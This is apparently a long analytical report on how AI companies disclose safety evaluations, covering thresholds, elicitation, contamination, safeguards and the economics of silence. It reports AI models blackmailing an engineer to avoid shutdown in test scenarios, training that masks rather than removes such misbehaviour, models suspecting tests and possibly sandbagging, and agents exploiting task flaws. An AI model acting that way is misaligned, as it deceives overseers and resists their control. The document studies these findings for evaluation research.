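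A company can conclude from a test score that a model is not dangerous only if it has reason to think a dangerous model would have scored higher. Stein-Perlman found that companies published many scores but seldom gave such a reason. For example, OpenAI reported four biology tests of o3. The model did so well on one that OpenAI described the test as close to saturation, meaning it could hardly measure further improvement. On the other three, o3 matched or beat human experts. OpenAI concluded that its models were only "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, but did not explain how it decided that o3 had not yet reached that point.

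Google DeepMind gave results from six multiple-choice tests without comparing them with human scores or stating what scores it would have considered concerning. Anthropic named thresholds for many of its tests, but it mostly didn't explain what the thresholds meant or which tests had decided the outcome. On cyberattacks, OpenAI argued that its models could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level hacking exercises. Its Deep Research system had solved 70% of them, but OpenAI did not say what percentage would be sufficient.

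Stein-Perlman also complained about elicitation, the work of getting the best performance out of a model, for example by giving it tools or letting it try more than once. Poor elicitation makes a model look weaker, and therefore safer, than it is. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research skills, but the score was about 0.72 when it recalculated the result to allow for several attempts. Meta reported low scores on a set of hacking tests, but other researchers used better elicitation to raise the score on one group of them from 5% to 100%. Meta's model turned out not to have dangerous hacking skills, but Meta's tests were not good enough to establish that.

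Stein-Perlman admits that he picked striking examples because companies publish too little about elicitation for a systematic study. The examples prove that large errors happen. His broader claim that companies' reports understate their models' abilities overall may be right, but the examples don't support it.

One reader of the post defended the companies' high thresholds. The reader argued that existing tests don't require a model to keep track of a long project or learn as it goes, so a model might beat experts on a test and still be of little use to someone building a weapon. This is a reasonable argument, but a company that relies on it should make it in the report, where biologists could challenge it. The reader conceded that the argument doesn't explain why Anthropic thought that Claude Opus 4 might be dangerous and that the closely related Claude Sonnet 4 was not.

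The thresholds are missing from the reports because companies' safety frameworks, the policies that set out how they will manage catastrophic risks, don't define them clearly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks published by twelve AI companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words like "severe" without a measurable condition. A company can't tell readers how close its model came to being too dangerous if it hasn't decided in advance what would count as too dangerous.

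### What the STREAM standard requires

Stein-Perlman's post is one critic's reading. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) examined reports on the same generation of models more systematically in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*. They scored the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM, the 28-criterion standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. At most 23 criteria apply to any one test because some are alternatives, such as those for human and automated graders.

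For most tests, two of the researchers separately judged whether the company had met each criterion fully, partly or not at all. All three researchers then settled any disagreements and sent the results to the companies for comment. McCaslin had also led the work on STREAM, so this was not an independent trial of the standard. The companies had written their reports before STREAM existed, and Reed and colleagues chose these three reports because they were among the most detailed available.

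Together, the reports at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria, but no single account of a test came close. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test of o3 and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. Each company could therefore improve its reports a good deal by copying what its competitors already publish.

None of the reports met any of the remaining seven criteria. No company gave an example test question, fully described its elicitation, or stated what evidence would prove its conclusion wrong. The last omission confirms the main point of Stein-Perlman's critique for these three reports.

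Details like these can reverse the impression a result gives. OpenAI tested o3 on questions about troubleshooting virology experiments and asked it to choose a single correct answer. o3 scored 59%, the same as its predecessor o1, and so seemed to have made no progress. SecureBio, which created the test, later gave both models a harder version that required them to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. OpenAI had broken no rule, because it had disclosed the single-answer format and SecureBio had not yet published its recommended method. But a reader without specialist knowledge could not have known that the easier format might hide an improvement.

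Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other sources, the model scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The experts had taken a harder version of one test, so that comparison favours the model. The company could have published the human scores without revealing any test questions.

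STREAM lets companies withhold dangerous or sensitive material. A company can black out parts of its example question, and it can omit other sensitive details and still meet a criterion if an outside party confirms them. Reed and colleagues accept that publishing a whole test could contaminate it, but they argue that one example would tell readers a lot while the rest stayed private. For instance, Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 includes a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons. A single question would show whether the test requires simple recall of facts or the kind of planning that a weapon-maker would need.

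Of the four components of a measurement, STREAM requires a company to disclose most of the metric definition and the metric value, and allows it to withhold nearly all of the test items. STREAM covers only tests with fixed questions and answers, so it does not provide a reporting standard for trials of whether a model helps real people with laboratory work, or for experts' attempts to provoke harmful answers.

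### More recent system cards

All of these studies looked at models from 2025 or earlier, and newer system cards contain more evidence. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that Anthropic gave more information about contamination (overlap between training data and tests), and more comparisons with other models, than OpenAI and Google did in the cards Simula reviewed. This may be progress, since none of the companies in the 2025 index disclosed the extent of this overlap. Anthropic also included results from tests by the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body.

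Outsiders still can't repeat much of the work. According to Simula, some of Anthropic's headline results depend on internal testing frameworks, proprietary methods, large computing budgets or versions of the model that the public can't use. Simula found that this was common among leading developers. A researcher who gets a lower score from the public version of a model can't tell whether Anthropic made a mistake or ran a different test.

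Because OpenAI changes its tests over time, readers also can't use its older cards to work out whether GPT-6 Astra is safer than the model it replaced.

### Testing with and without safeguards

A model can be safe because it lacks dangerous knowledge or because it refuses to share it. A company therefore needs to measure both what the model can do with its safeguards off and how it behaves with them on. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski et al., 2025) found that most companies reported only one of these. OpenAI had published both for o1. Anthropic had reported tests on versions of Claude that rarely refused requests, but not the same tests with safeguards on. For Gemini 1.5, Google had reported results only with safeguards on.

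The researchers, who work at the safety organisation FAR.AI, ran both kinds of test on four models. They first asked chemistry questions that indicate dangerous knowledge but are harmless enough not to trigger a refusal. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone trying to build a chemical weapon might make, and counted how often each model complied. Three of the models show why one number is not enough:

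| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests with which the model complied |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

GPT-4o and o1 look equally dangerous if only their knowledge is compared, although GPT-4o complied more than three times as often. Comparing only compliance makes o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro look equally safe, but someone who stole o1 or got around its safeguards would have a model with considerably more chemistry knowledge than Gemini 1.5 Pro.

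These results illustrate the argument and are not a safety assessment of the models. Bowen and colleagues had no access to versions without safeguards, so they used the harmless questions as a substitute. They also acknowledge that their thresholds for calling a model risky, 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance, were arbitrary.

Reporting results both with and without safeguards matters for any claim about how well the safeguards work, because the model without them is often the right baseline. If a company reports only that its model with safeguards complies with 5% of dangerous requests, readers can't tell whether the safeguards lowered that rate from 90% or from 6%.

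Usually, only the developer can test a model without its safeguards, so Bowen and colleagues want government institutes to have access to that version under strict security. They also say a company should at least disclose whether the model passed a dangerous-capability threshold set in advance, and preferably publish the scores. This minimum disclosure would help readers only if the company also explained the threshold, and Stein-Perlman found that explanation missing.

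### Two ways to support a claim about political bias

OpenAI and Anthropic have each tried to show that their chatbots treat politics fairly, but they disclosed different parts of the measurement. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how often political bias appears in ChatGPT's live traffic. Anthropic instead published a constructed test of even-handedness.

OpenAI's approach estimates what happens in real conversations, which matters more to users. Outsiders can't repeat it because they don't have the conversations. Such an estimate also depends heavily on the denominator, meaning which replies are counted in the total. Suppose one in 10,000 of a chatbot's replies is politically biased. If only 1% of its replies concern politics, and these include all the biased ones, then one in 100 political replies is biased. The company could truthfully publish either figure. Grading errors matter here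 too, as they do for the mental-health figures.

Outsiders can do much more with a published test. A critic who thinks the prompts favour one side can write others, and a rival company can run the same test on its own model. Being able to inspect the test's definition of political bias is especially valuable because people disagree about what counts. But a high score on the test's prompts doesn't show how often users get slanted answers to questions the designers never thought of, and developers can train a model on the published prompts to raise its score.

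## Does publishing a safety test spoil it?

Companies have a reason to keep their safety tests private, because publication can damage a test in four ways: the items can enter a model's training data, developers can tune a model on them, an agent with web access can look up the answers, and a model can recognise the test and behave differently. These problems justify withholding the test items far more than they justify withholding the metric's definition or value.

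### Why a leak matters

Even a partial leak can create a false improvement. Suppose a model gives harmful replies to 10% of unfamiliar prompts but has learned safe replies to 200 of a test's 500 prompts from its training data. It will fail on about 30 of the other 300, so the company will measure a failure rate of 6%. That is 40% lower than the true rate for new prompts, but users who ask new questions will see no improvement.

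Contamination is more dangerous in some safety tests than in others. If a model trains on leaked questions about chemical weapons, it will score higher and look more dangerous than it is, which might delay a release but won't hide a threat. If it trains on leaked prompts from a test of refusals, it will look safer than it is.

A company also can't undo a leak, because other people may have copied the test items and models may already have learned from them. The company can write a new test, but then it can't compare the new scores with older models' scores on the old test. So it is reasonable to be careful with test items even before anyone has proved that a leak has done harm.

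### What happened to SWE-bench Verified

Some of the most detailed evidence of contamination comes from SWE-bench Verified, a coding test that OpenAI released in August 2024. In each of its 500 tasks, a model reads a description of a fault in a real open-source software project and writes a fix, which automated checks accept or reject. AI companies widely used the test to show progress until OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) advised them to stop.

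OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task, over 15 turns, to find out what they had memorized. All three could reproduce the original programmer's fix, or exact details of the task description, for at least some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 repeated a comment from the original code word for word.

A model that remembers a task doesn't necessarily score higher because of it. Better evidence of inflated scores is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the checks required a setting called "edit_only", which the instructions never mentioned. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it remembered the setting from a later version of the software. Those 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the test, while the best score had risen by only six percentage points in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. Memory could therefore add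 about as much to a score as those six months of apparent progress, though older models may have benefited from it too.

OpenAI did not estimate how much contamination raised any model's total score. GPT-5 could see the correct fixes while it asked its questions and could have given hints, so OpenAI used another model to check for them. The fixes were public before anyone turned them into a test, so models might have learned them even if OpenAI had never published the benchmark. The audit is therefore stronger evidence against building tests from public material than against publishing original prompts.

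*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) looked for memorised questions in a different way. One of its methods was to hide part of a multiple-choice question, such as one of the options, and ask the model to fill it in. Knowledge of the subject gives little help in guessing the wording of a wrong option, so a model that supplies the exact words has probably seen the question. Across six models, 72.5% of 513 public questions produced signs of memorisation. Some of these signs are weak, because a partial match could be a good guess. DeepSeek-R1 partly reconstructed the missing text in 76.6% of cases but never reproduced it exactly.

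Developers can't solve the problem just by deleting exact copies of a test from their training data. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on language models, describes experiments in which training on altered or partly hidden test items raised scores almost as much as training on clean data from the same field. OpenAI recommends password-protecting test files and adding a "canary string", a unique piece of text that developers can search for and filter out. Neither measure keeps a blog post that paraphrases the questions out of the training data.

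### Evidence from safety tests

Most contamination research is about tests of what models can do. Two studies are closer to safety because they test classifiers that screen a chatbot's prompts for harmful requests or attacks before it answers.

A good way to detect contamination is to write new items that closely match the public ones and see whether scores fall. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten classifiers in a similar way, using 1,300 prompts from public sources and 145 new ones. The classifiers scored between 6.5 and 57.2 percentage points lower on the new prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B, which had the highest score on the public prompts, fell from 91.0% to 33.8%.

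The two sets of prompts aren't closely matched, though, because about 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with only ten of the new ones. A classifier that lets almost everything through will do well on harmless prompts, so it will score higher on the public set even if it has memorised nothing. The totals in Young's paper allow a rough correction for this. ShieldGemma-9B had a gap of 27.8 points between the two sets, but it caught about a third of the harmful public prompts and a quarter of the harmful new ones, so most of its gap comes from the mix of prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B caught about 91% of the harmful public prompts and only 30% of the harmful new ones, a drop that the mix doesn't explain.

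Even Qwen3Guard's result might not be due to contamination. Young designed the new prompts to hide bad intentions behind a professional setting. In one, a person who claims to work for a vendor asks, "What's the process for accessing your vendor database?" A classifier might allow this because it looks like an ordinary question. Young acknowledges that the study can't prove contamination.

*GuardNet* (2026) reports an even larger drop. A detector called protectai-v2 got a perfect F1 score of 1 on a test that overlapped with public data, and 0 on 200 prompts published after the detector's release. The paper attributes the drop to memorisation. But the 200 prompts came from JailbreakBench, which includes plainly worded harmful requests. A detector designed mainly to catch disguised attacks could miss those even if memorisation played no part. Young used JailbreakBench as one of the public sources,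 so whether a test counts as unseen depends on when the developer trained the model.

Both studies are good reason to distrust a safety score based only on public prompts, but neither isolates the effect of publication. That would require comparing old and new prompts of the same kind and difficulty.

### Developers can train on their own tests

The clearest evidence that a safety test can lose its value comes from Anthropic, in a case where publication was not the cause. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied a test that puts a model in fictional situations where it could reach its goal by acting unethically, for example by blackmailing an engineer who plans to shut it down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases.

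The researchers generated tens of thousands of similar situations and trained the model on examples of good behaviour in them. About 10,000 examples in which the assistant avoided the bad action reduced the rate to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples reduced it to about 1%.

Training on situations like those in the test produced the fall from 22% to 1%, but it did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, which the researchers had kept out of the training. A reader who saw only the test result would wrongly think Anthropic had nearly solved the problem. Kutasov and colleagues warn that this kind of training makes bad behaviour harder to detect without doing much to reduce it. Anthropic had used it on Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose blackmail rate was close to zero. In situations unlike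 the training examples, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not had this training. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments on Sonnet 4.

Training worked better when the researchers used conversations they had written in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice. These conversations produced the same improvement on the original test with about one twenty-eighth as much data, and they also improved the results of an automated audit. Readers could not have learned from the test score alone which of the two models had improved more broadly.

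Claude Sonnet 4 had finished the main stage of its training before Anthropic published the test, so it couldn't have picked up the situations from the internet. The researchers were able to train for the test because they knew what was in it, and they would have known that even if Anthropic had never published it. Keeping a test secret from the public therefore doesn't stop the company that trains the model from training for it.

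Outside evaluators worry about this too. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, UK AISI, the British government's AI testing body, asks for protections such as guarantees that companies won't log its test prompts. Otherwise, a company could record a secret test the first time it was run and train on it before the next run.

### Agents can find the answers online

Some AI agents search the web, so they can find published answers during a test. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this on six sets of medical questions. They mainly tested Tongyi Deep Research, an agent whose searches and reasoning they could inspect, and used another language model to decide whether a web page gave away the answer.

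On MedMCQA, one of the older sets, the agent came across the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. Its score on the full set rose from 72.5% without web search to 87.3% with it, but leaked answers probably explain only a small part of that gain. The agent was right 97.5% of the time when it found an explicit answer but no separate copy of the question's background, and 84.4% of the time when its search results merely pointed towards the test. If a leaked answer adds that 13-point difference on a quarter of the questions, it raises the total score by only about three points.

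Wang and colleagues estimate the largest effect at up to 4%, or a few answers, on a set of 149 difficult questions. Their estimates assume that questions with leaked answers are about as hard as the others. They also found the problem in a commercial product, Gemini Deep Research, which visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 sampled questions from another medical set.

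Evaluators can reduce this risk without keeping the whole test secret. They can block certain websites, run the agent in a closed environment or keep a record of its searches for others to inspect. The risk is also smaller for many safety tests, such as requests for help with a crime, because there is no correct answer to look up, though an agent might still find a page that describes the request as part of a test.

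### Models can recognise a test

A model that knows it is being tested may behave better than it would with real users, or it may sandbag, which means hiding abilities that might worry its developer. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how the testing organisation Apollo tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging. Apollo gave the model reason to believe that high scores might lead to the removal of some of its knowledge or stop its release. GPT-5.5 still scored 100% on two versions of the test and 99.6% on a third.

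Apollo also read the model's reasoning and found moderate or strong signs that GPT-5.5 suspected it was being tested on alignment, meaning whether it would act as its developers intended. These signs appeared in 52% of the samples, compared with 0% of comparison samples. OpenAI concludes that the good scores are reassuring but that readers should not make too much of them, since a model that suspects a test might be honest only for that reason.

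The difference between 52% and 0% more likely comes from the situation Apollo described to the model, so these figures don't show that publication makes models more suspicious. A model can notice that a story is contrived even if it has never seen it before, so more realistic tests might help where secrecy won't.

Publication could still make the problem worse, because a model trained on text about a well-known blackmail test may recognise a new version of it. Kutasov and colleagues ruled this out by using models that had finished their main training before the test became public, but they did not measure how much difference publication would have made. To measure that, researchers would need to compare how often a model suspects it is being tested in published situations and in equally realistic unpublished ones.

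In this case, publishing a detailed description can also do some of the same damage as publishing the test items. If a company publishes the full plot of a scenario, a model may recognise it even if the exact prompts stay private.

### What the risk justifies keeping private

The argument for protecting test items is strong, especially when a company plans to reuse them, but secrecy isn't the only way to do it. *SDEval* (2025) proposes a safety test for models that handle both images and text. The test's items change over time, so a model has less chance to memorise them. A company could publish how such a test works and still use new items each time.

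The metric definition, by contrast, usually contains no prompts or answers. Suppose a company counts a reply as harmful if it encourages a user to stop taking prescribed medicine. A model that learns this rule during training has not learned the answers to a test, and it may even behave better. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, along with stories about well-behaved AI systems. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. A company can therefore expose a model to the rule without ruining the test, although a very detailed marking guide may reveal some of the test items.

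OpenAI makes a similar distinction in its advice to outside evaluators. It tells them to prefer private or newly written tasks, but it also wants their reports to describe the claim, the kind of tasks, and the checks for contamination and other problems, as far as security and confidentiality allow. One of its examples shows how much the rule for counting successes can change a result. METR, an organisation that estimates how long a task AI agents can complete, first estimated about 13 hours for GPT-5.4. The estimate fell to about six hours when METR stopped counting successes in which the model had exploited a flaw in the task.

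The score reveals even less, because a model can't learn the answers to a test from the fact that it failed 3% of it. The argument hardly applies to figures on live use, since next month's conversations don't exist yet. OpenAI could therefore publish the absolute rate of bad replies in ChatGPT's live traffic without compromising a future measurement.

A secret test can become less reliable if a developer sees too many scores from it. Suppose a developer makes 100 versions of a model, each of which gives safe replies 90% of the time, and tries them all on a secret test of 500 prompts. If their scores vary independently, the best version will probably score about 93%. The developer can then choose that version and report a 7% failure rate, although users will still get unsafe replies 10% of the time. The solution is to limit the number of attempts and disclose how many there were, not to hide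 the final score from the public.

### Does a published definition become a target?

The best argument for keeping even the metric definition private is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to become less useful once people make it a target. If a company publishes its rule about prescribed medicine and journalists track the harmful-reply rate every quarter, staff will be under pressure to lower it. They could train the chatbot to refuse all questions about medicines. The rate would fall almost to zero, but people with urgent questions about side effects would get no help.

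This can happen, but keeping the definition secret wouldn't prevent it. The company's staff already know the definition and may have their own reasons to lower the number. Publication adds outside pressure, but it also lets doctors see that the metric ignores unhelpful refusals and ask the company to count those too. If the definition stays secret, the company can report the same fall without outsiders knowing how the company lowered the number.

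Goodhart's law is a better reason for secrecy when an outside body writes the test, because the developer can't aim for grading rules it doesn't know. UK AISI wants to share enough for others to trust its results without revealing its full method. An outside evaluator could do this by publishing what it counts as harmful and keeping some of the detailed grading rules private.

A second measure that the developer doesn't train for is also useful. Kutasov and colleagues had kept separate audits, and used them to discover that their first result was misleading. A company that publishes a target can do the same and report both figures.

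### Secret tests can contain mistakes

Keeping a test private also prevents outsiders from finding its errors. Experts can easily miss them, as they did with SWE-bench Verified. In 2024, three software engineers independently reviewed each task in an earlier set of 1,699, and OpenAI kept 500 that seemed sound. For a later audit, OpenAI chose 138 of those 500 that its o3 model did not consistently solve, and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious problems in about 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

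The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a check that rejected correct solutions because they did not match a detail of the original fix. One check looked for a function called "get_annotation", a name that was not in the instructions, so a programmer who fixed the bug but chose another name would fail. In another 18.8% of the tasks, the checks tested for features that were not in the description.

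OpenAI chose to review tasks that were difficult for models, so the error rate for the whole test is probably lower than 59.4%. But the 82 bad tasks are more than 16% of the full 500. If none of them accepted an honest solution, even a perfect programmer would score only about 84%. The best model had already reached 80.9%, so readers could easily have mistaken faults in the test for the limits of AI.

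OpenAI had created SWE-bench Verified, so this check was not entirely independent. But because the tasks were public, others could examine them too. Epoch AI, an independent research institute, reviewed the test and now labels it "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

OpenAI then found similar problems in SWE-bench Pro, another organisation's test. The company had recommended it as a replacement, partly because its models seemed to remember less of it. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes OpenAI's audit of the test's 731 public tasks. An automated screen flagged 286 as suspicious. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of these broken, while human engineers put the number at 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

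The best models had passed 80.3% of those tasks. If 30% were broken, the models must have passed broken tasks that made up at least a tenth of the test. Some of the checks were too weak and accepted incomplete fixes. In a safety test, a check that is too weak could be worse than one that is too strict, because it might accept harmful replies and make a model look safe. For example, a grader might pass dangerous advice because it comes with a polite warning.

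Publishing a test doesn't guarantee that anyone will find its mistakes quickly. SWE-bench Verified had been public for 18 months before OpenAI released its audit, which took a lot of expert work. OpenAI notes that AI models now make such reviews easier. Reviewers who agree to keep the items confidential could also look for errors in a test that is still in use.

Once a company retires a test, contamination is no longer a good reason to keep it secret, unless the company still uses close variants. If OpenAI no longer uses the fixed mental-health conversations from its earlier tests of ChatGPT, it would need another reason, such as privacy, to withhold them.

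## What other reasons do companies have to withhold, and what should silence tell us?

Contamination is a reason to protect test items, but companies have other reasons to withhold data. The details of a measurement could help someone cause harm, expose users' private lives or give a competitor something to copy. A bad figure could lead to lawsuits and bad press, and readers might compare figures that don't measure the same thing.

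The Canadian AI Safety Institute makes the official case for withholding some of this material in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by ISED, the Canadian government's innovation department. The guidance is for anyone who evaluates AI systems, including the companies that build them. It tells evaluators to "maximize transparency" by default, but lists three kinds of material they may need to withhold: datasets with dangerous contents, insights from attempts to break a system's safeguards, and test sets that could leak into training data. It doesn't discuss users' privacy, trade secrets or legal exposure, so a company with one of those concerns has to give its own justification for withholding data.

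### What each reason protects

A test of whether a model could help someone build a weapon may need detailed questions with correct answers. ISED advises evaluators to keep such questions private and instead describe how they created and checked the dataset, perhaps with some artificial examples. It gives similar advice about methods for getting around a model's safeguards.

Publishing a metric's definition is usually harmless. Saying that a grader counts "replies that give usable help with a weapon" doesn't help anyone build one, though a marking guide that lists the correct steps would be dangerous. An overall score also reveals little. A breakdown by type of attack could show people where a product is weakest, so a company might publish the overall score immediately and the breakdown after fixing the problem.

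Privacy is the best reason to withhold raw conversations. People tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages, and these details can identify them even after their names are removed. Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, says in its policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, that it uses software to remove personal and sensitive data before sharing conversations. That may be enough for people who came to the site to test chatbots, but it is weaker protection for someone who has described a suicide attempt. Test items adapted from real conversations need the same care, though a company can avoid the problem by asking experts to write new ones.

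Privacy rarely justifies withholding a number. OpenAI's figure of 0.07% for psychosis and mania covered about 560,000 people and identified none of them. The same rate among 10,000 users in a small town would cover seven people, and their neighbours might guess who they were. A company can prevent this by combining small groups.

Trade secrets are harder for an outsider to judge, but some evidence suggests that users' conversations are valuable to competitors. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) trained a model on mixtures with different amounts of data from Arena (then called Chatbot Arena). The model won 23.5% of its comparisons on a related test, ArenaHard, when the mixture had no Arena data, and 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of it. Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts graded by a language model, so the result doesn't show how much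 a model would gain on the live site. Even so, a rival would probably benefit from a company's conversations, or from test prompts that the company had paid clinicians to write.

A rival would gain much less from the rule for counting harmful replies. Copying it would mainly make the two companies' figures easier to compare. A company could reasonably keep its grader's code secret as long as it published the grader's error rates. If the total number of conversations would reveal how well a product is selling, the company can give percentages instead.

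The legal and reputational risk of publishing an evaluation comes mainly from the metric's value, which is the part the public most needs. If a company reported that 7% of its replies to suicidal users were inadequate, a bereaved family's lawyer could cite the figure as proof that the company knew about the problem. Journalists can also multiply a small rate by a large number of users, as Platformer did with OpenAI's estimates.

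These costs explain a company's silence but don't justify it, because a figure that matters in a lawsuit usually matters to users too. A better argument for some confidentiality is that companies may stop measuring if they expect every measurement to end up in court, and then even the staff who could reduce the harm won't know how common it is. This is a reason to let an outside body see the figures in confidence. But once a company has announced a 65% fall in bad replies, it can't fairly withhold the starting rate just because the rate looks bad.

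Companies are right to worry about unfair comparisons. Suppose two companies' chatbots each give harmful replies 1% of the time. One company's grader catches 90% of these replies, the other's catches 45%, and neither raises false alarms. The first company will report a rate of 0.9% and the second 0.45%, so the company with the worse grader will look twice as safe. ISED gives the simpler example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. Its 95% confidence interval is 74% to 89%, so another model that scores 87 isn't necessarily better.

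In both examples, the companies should publish their graders' sensitivity and the confidence intervals so that readers can see whether a comparison is fair.

| Reason | Metric definition | Metric value | Test items | Raw user data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Withhold only dangerous details in the marking guide | Withhold breakdowns that reveal an unfixed weakness | Withhold dangerous items | Withhold dangerous conversations |
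| Privacy | Publish | Publish, but combine very small groups | Withhold items based on real conversations | Withhold |
| Trade secrets | Publish the counting rule, but not necessarily the grader's code | Publish rates, but not necessarily totals | Withhold most items that were costly to create | Withhold |
| Legal and reputational exposure | Publish | Publish, especially if the company has claimed an improvement | No reason to withhold | No reason to withhold beyond privacy |
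| Unfair comparisons | Publish | Publish with error rates and uncertainty | No reason to withhold | No reason to withhold |

The table covers what a company should tell the public. ISED distinguishes the public from trusted bodies, such as governments and independent overseers, and from the developers who have to fix a system's faults. Trusted bodies may see sensitive material under suitable controls, so a company with a good reason to keep dangerous test questions off the internet can seldom use that reason to withhold them from a government tester.

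### Why silence can be bad news

Companies with good results have an incentive to publish them, so readers can infer something when a company withholds its results. Two economists worked out the consequences of this incentive in 1981.

Imagine three AI companies whose chatbots fail a safety test 1%, 5% and 20% of the time. Customers know the three rates, but not which company has which, and they prefer safer products. If all three companies stay silent, customers will expect each chatbot to fail about 8.7% of the time, the average. The 1% company is better than that, so it publishes its result. Customers now expect the other two to average 12.5%, so the 5% company publishes too. Customers can then tell that the company still silent is the one with the 20% rate. Economists call this process unravelling.

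Unravelling can happen without competition. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a single seller of boxes of apples who can stay silent about how many a box holds but can't lie. If the seller promises at least six, a buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. If the seller promises nothing, the buyer should assume that the box is empty.

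Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) proves a similar result for a salesman who can conceal facts about a product but can't misreport them. Buyers assume that anything he conceals is unfavourable, so he does best by revealing everything relevant to their decision.

These results hold only if disclosure costs nothing and buyers can check it, know that the seller has the information, and draw the right conclusion from silence.

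Buyers have no way to check many AI safety claims. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which is easy to verify, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague. "Harmful replies fell by 70%" is more like the doctor's claim if the company doesn't define a harmful reply. A company with weak safeguards could choose a favorable definition and announce the same number, so a company with strong safeguards gains little from announcing it. The safer company therefore has a commercial reason to publish its definition or pay for an outside check.

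When buyers can't verify quality, Grossman's solution is a warranty against something they can observe. Car buyers can't easily tell how well a car was built, but they can tell when it breaks down, so they should be suspicious of a seller who won't offer a full warranty against breakdowns. An AI company could offer business customers a similar warranty against some failures, such as an agent deleting the wrong files. A warranty against emotional dependence would be much harder to write, because users may not notice the dependence and a chatbot is rarely its only possible cause.

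### When silence is harder to interpret

Robert Verrecchia, an accounting scholar, showed in 1983 that unravelling can stop partway if disclosure is costly, because companies then disclose only results good enough to justify the cost. A higher fixed cost means a company needs better news before it will disclose (Richardson 2001, *Discretionary Disclosure*).

Suppose many AI companies have failure rates spread evenly between 0% and 20%. A company that publishes its result loses as much business as it would if its failure rate were four percentage points higher. Companies with rates below 12% will publish, and the others will stay silent. Customers will correctly expect the silent companies to average 16%. A company at exactly 12% gains nothing by publishing, because the lost business would leave it in the same position as if it stayed silent and customers assumed its rate was 16%.

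If the cost doubles to eight points, only companies with failure rates below 4% will publish, and the rest will average 12%. A company with a rate of 5% would stay silent, and customers couldn't distinguish it from one with a rate of 20%.

The reasons for secrecy in the table can deter even safe companies from publishing, so they affect how much a reader should infer from silence. Keeping users' conversations private reveals almost nothing about a company's safety, because even the safest company would do it. Readers have more reason for suspicion when a company withholds its grader's error rates, since publishing them would endanger nobody.

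Unlike Verrecchia's fixed cost, legal exposure grows with a company's failure rate, so the worst companies have the most reason to withhold their data. If a company is silent because it fears being sued, readers should still treat its silence as bad news.

Readers also often don't know whether a company has measured something. Milgrom acknowledged that buyers in his model can verify a salesman's claim to have reported everything he knows. Ronald Dye's 1985 model covers the case where outsiders can't tell whether a company has any information to disclose.

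Suppose each of the three original companies had a 50% chance of running the safety test. A company that ran it and found a failure rate of 1% or 5% will publish. A silent company could be any of the three that never ran the test, or the 20% company that ran it and hid the result. These four possibilities are equally likely, and their average failure rate is 11.5%. The 20% company therefore looks much safer than it is, while a 1% company that never ran the test looks much worse. If each company had only a 10% chance of running the test, customers would expect a failure rate of about 9.1% from a silent company, barely above the overall average of 8.7%.

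A company can exploit this uncertainty by not saying what it has measured, or by not measuring at all. Publishing a list of the harms it measures would remove much of the doubt without exposing conversations or dangerous test questions.

OpenAI showed in October 2025 that it could estimate how many ChatGPT users show signs of distress, so its lack of newer estimates tells readers more than the silence of a company that has never published any. But it doesn't prove that the rates have gone up, since the headlines about the first estimates may have made OpenAI less willing to publish more.

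### Are people sceptical enough?

Even when people should treat silence as bad news, they may not. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this with a simple game. A sender had private information and chose whether to disclose it to a receiver, who then had to act with or without it. The study also recorded what senders expected receivers to do, and what receivers believed about withheld information.

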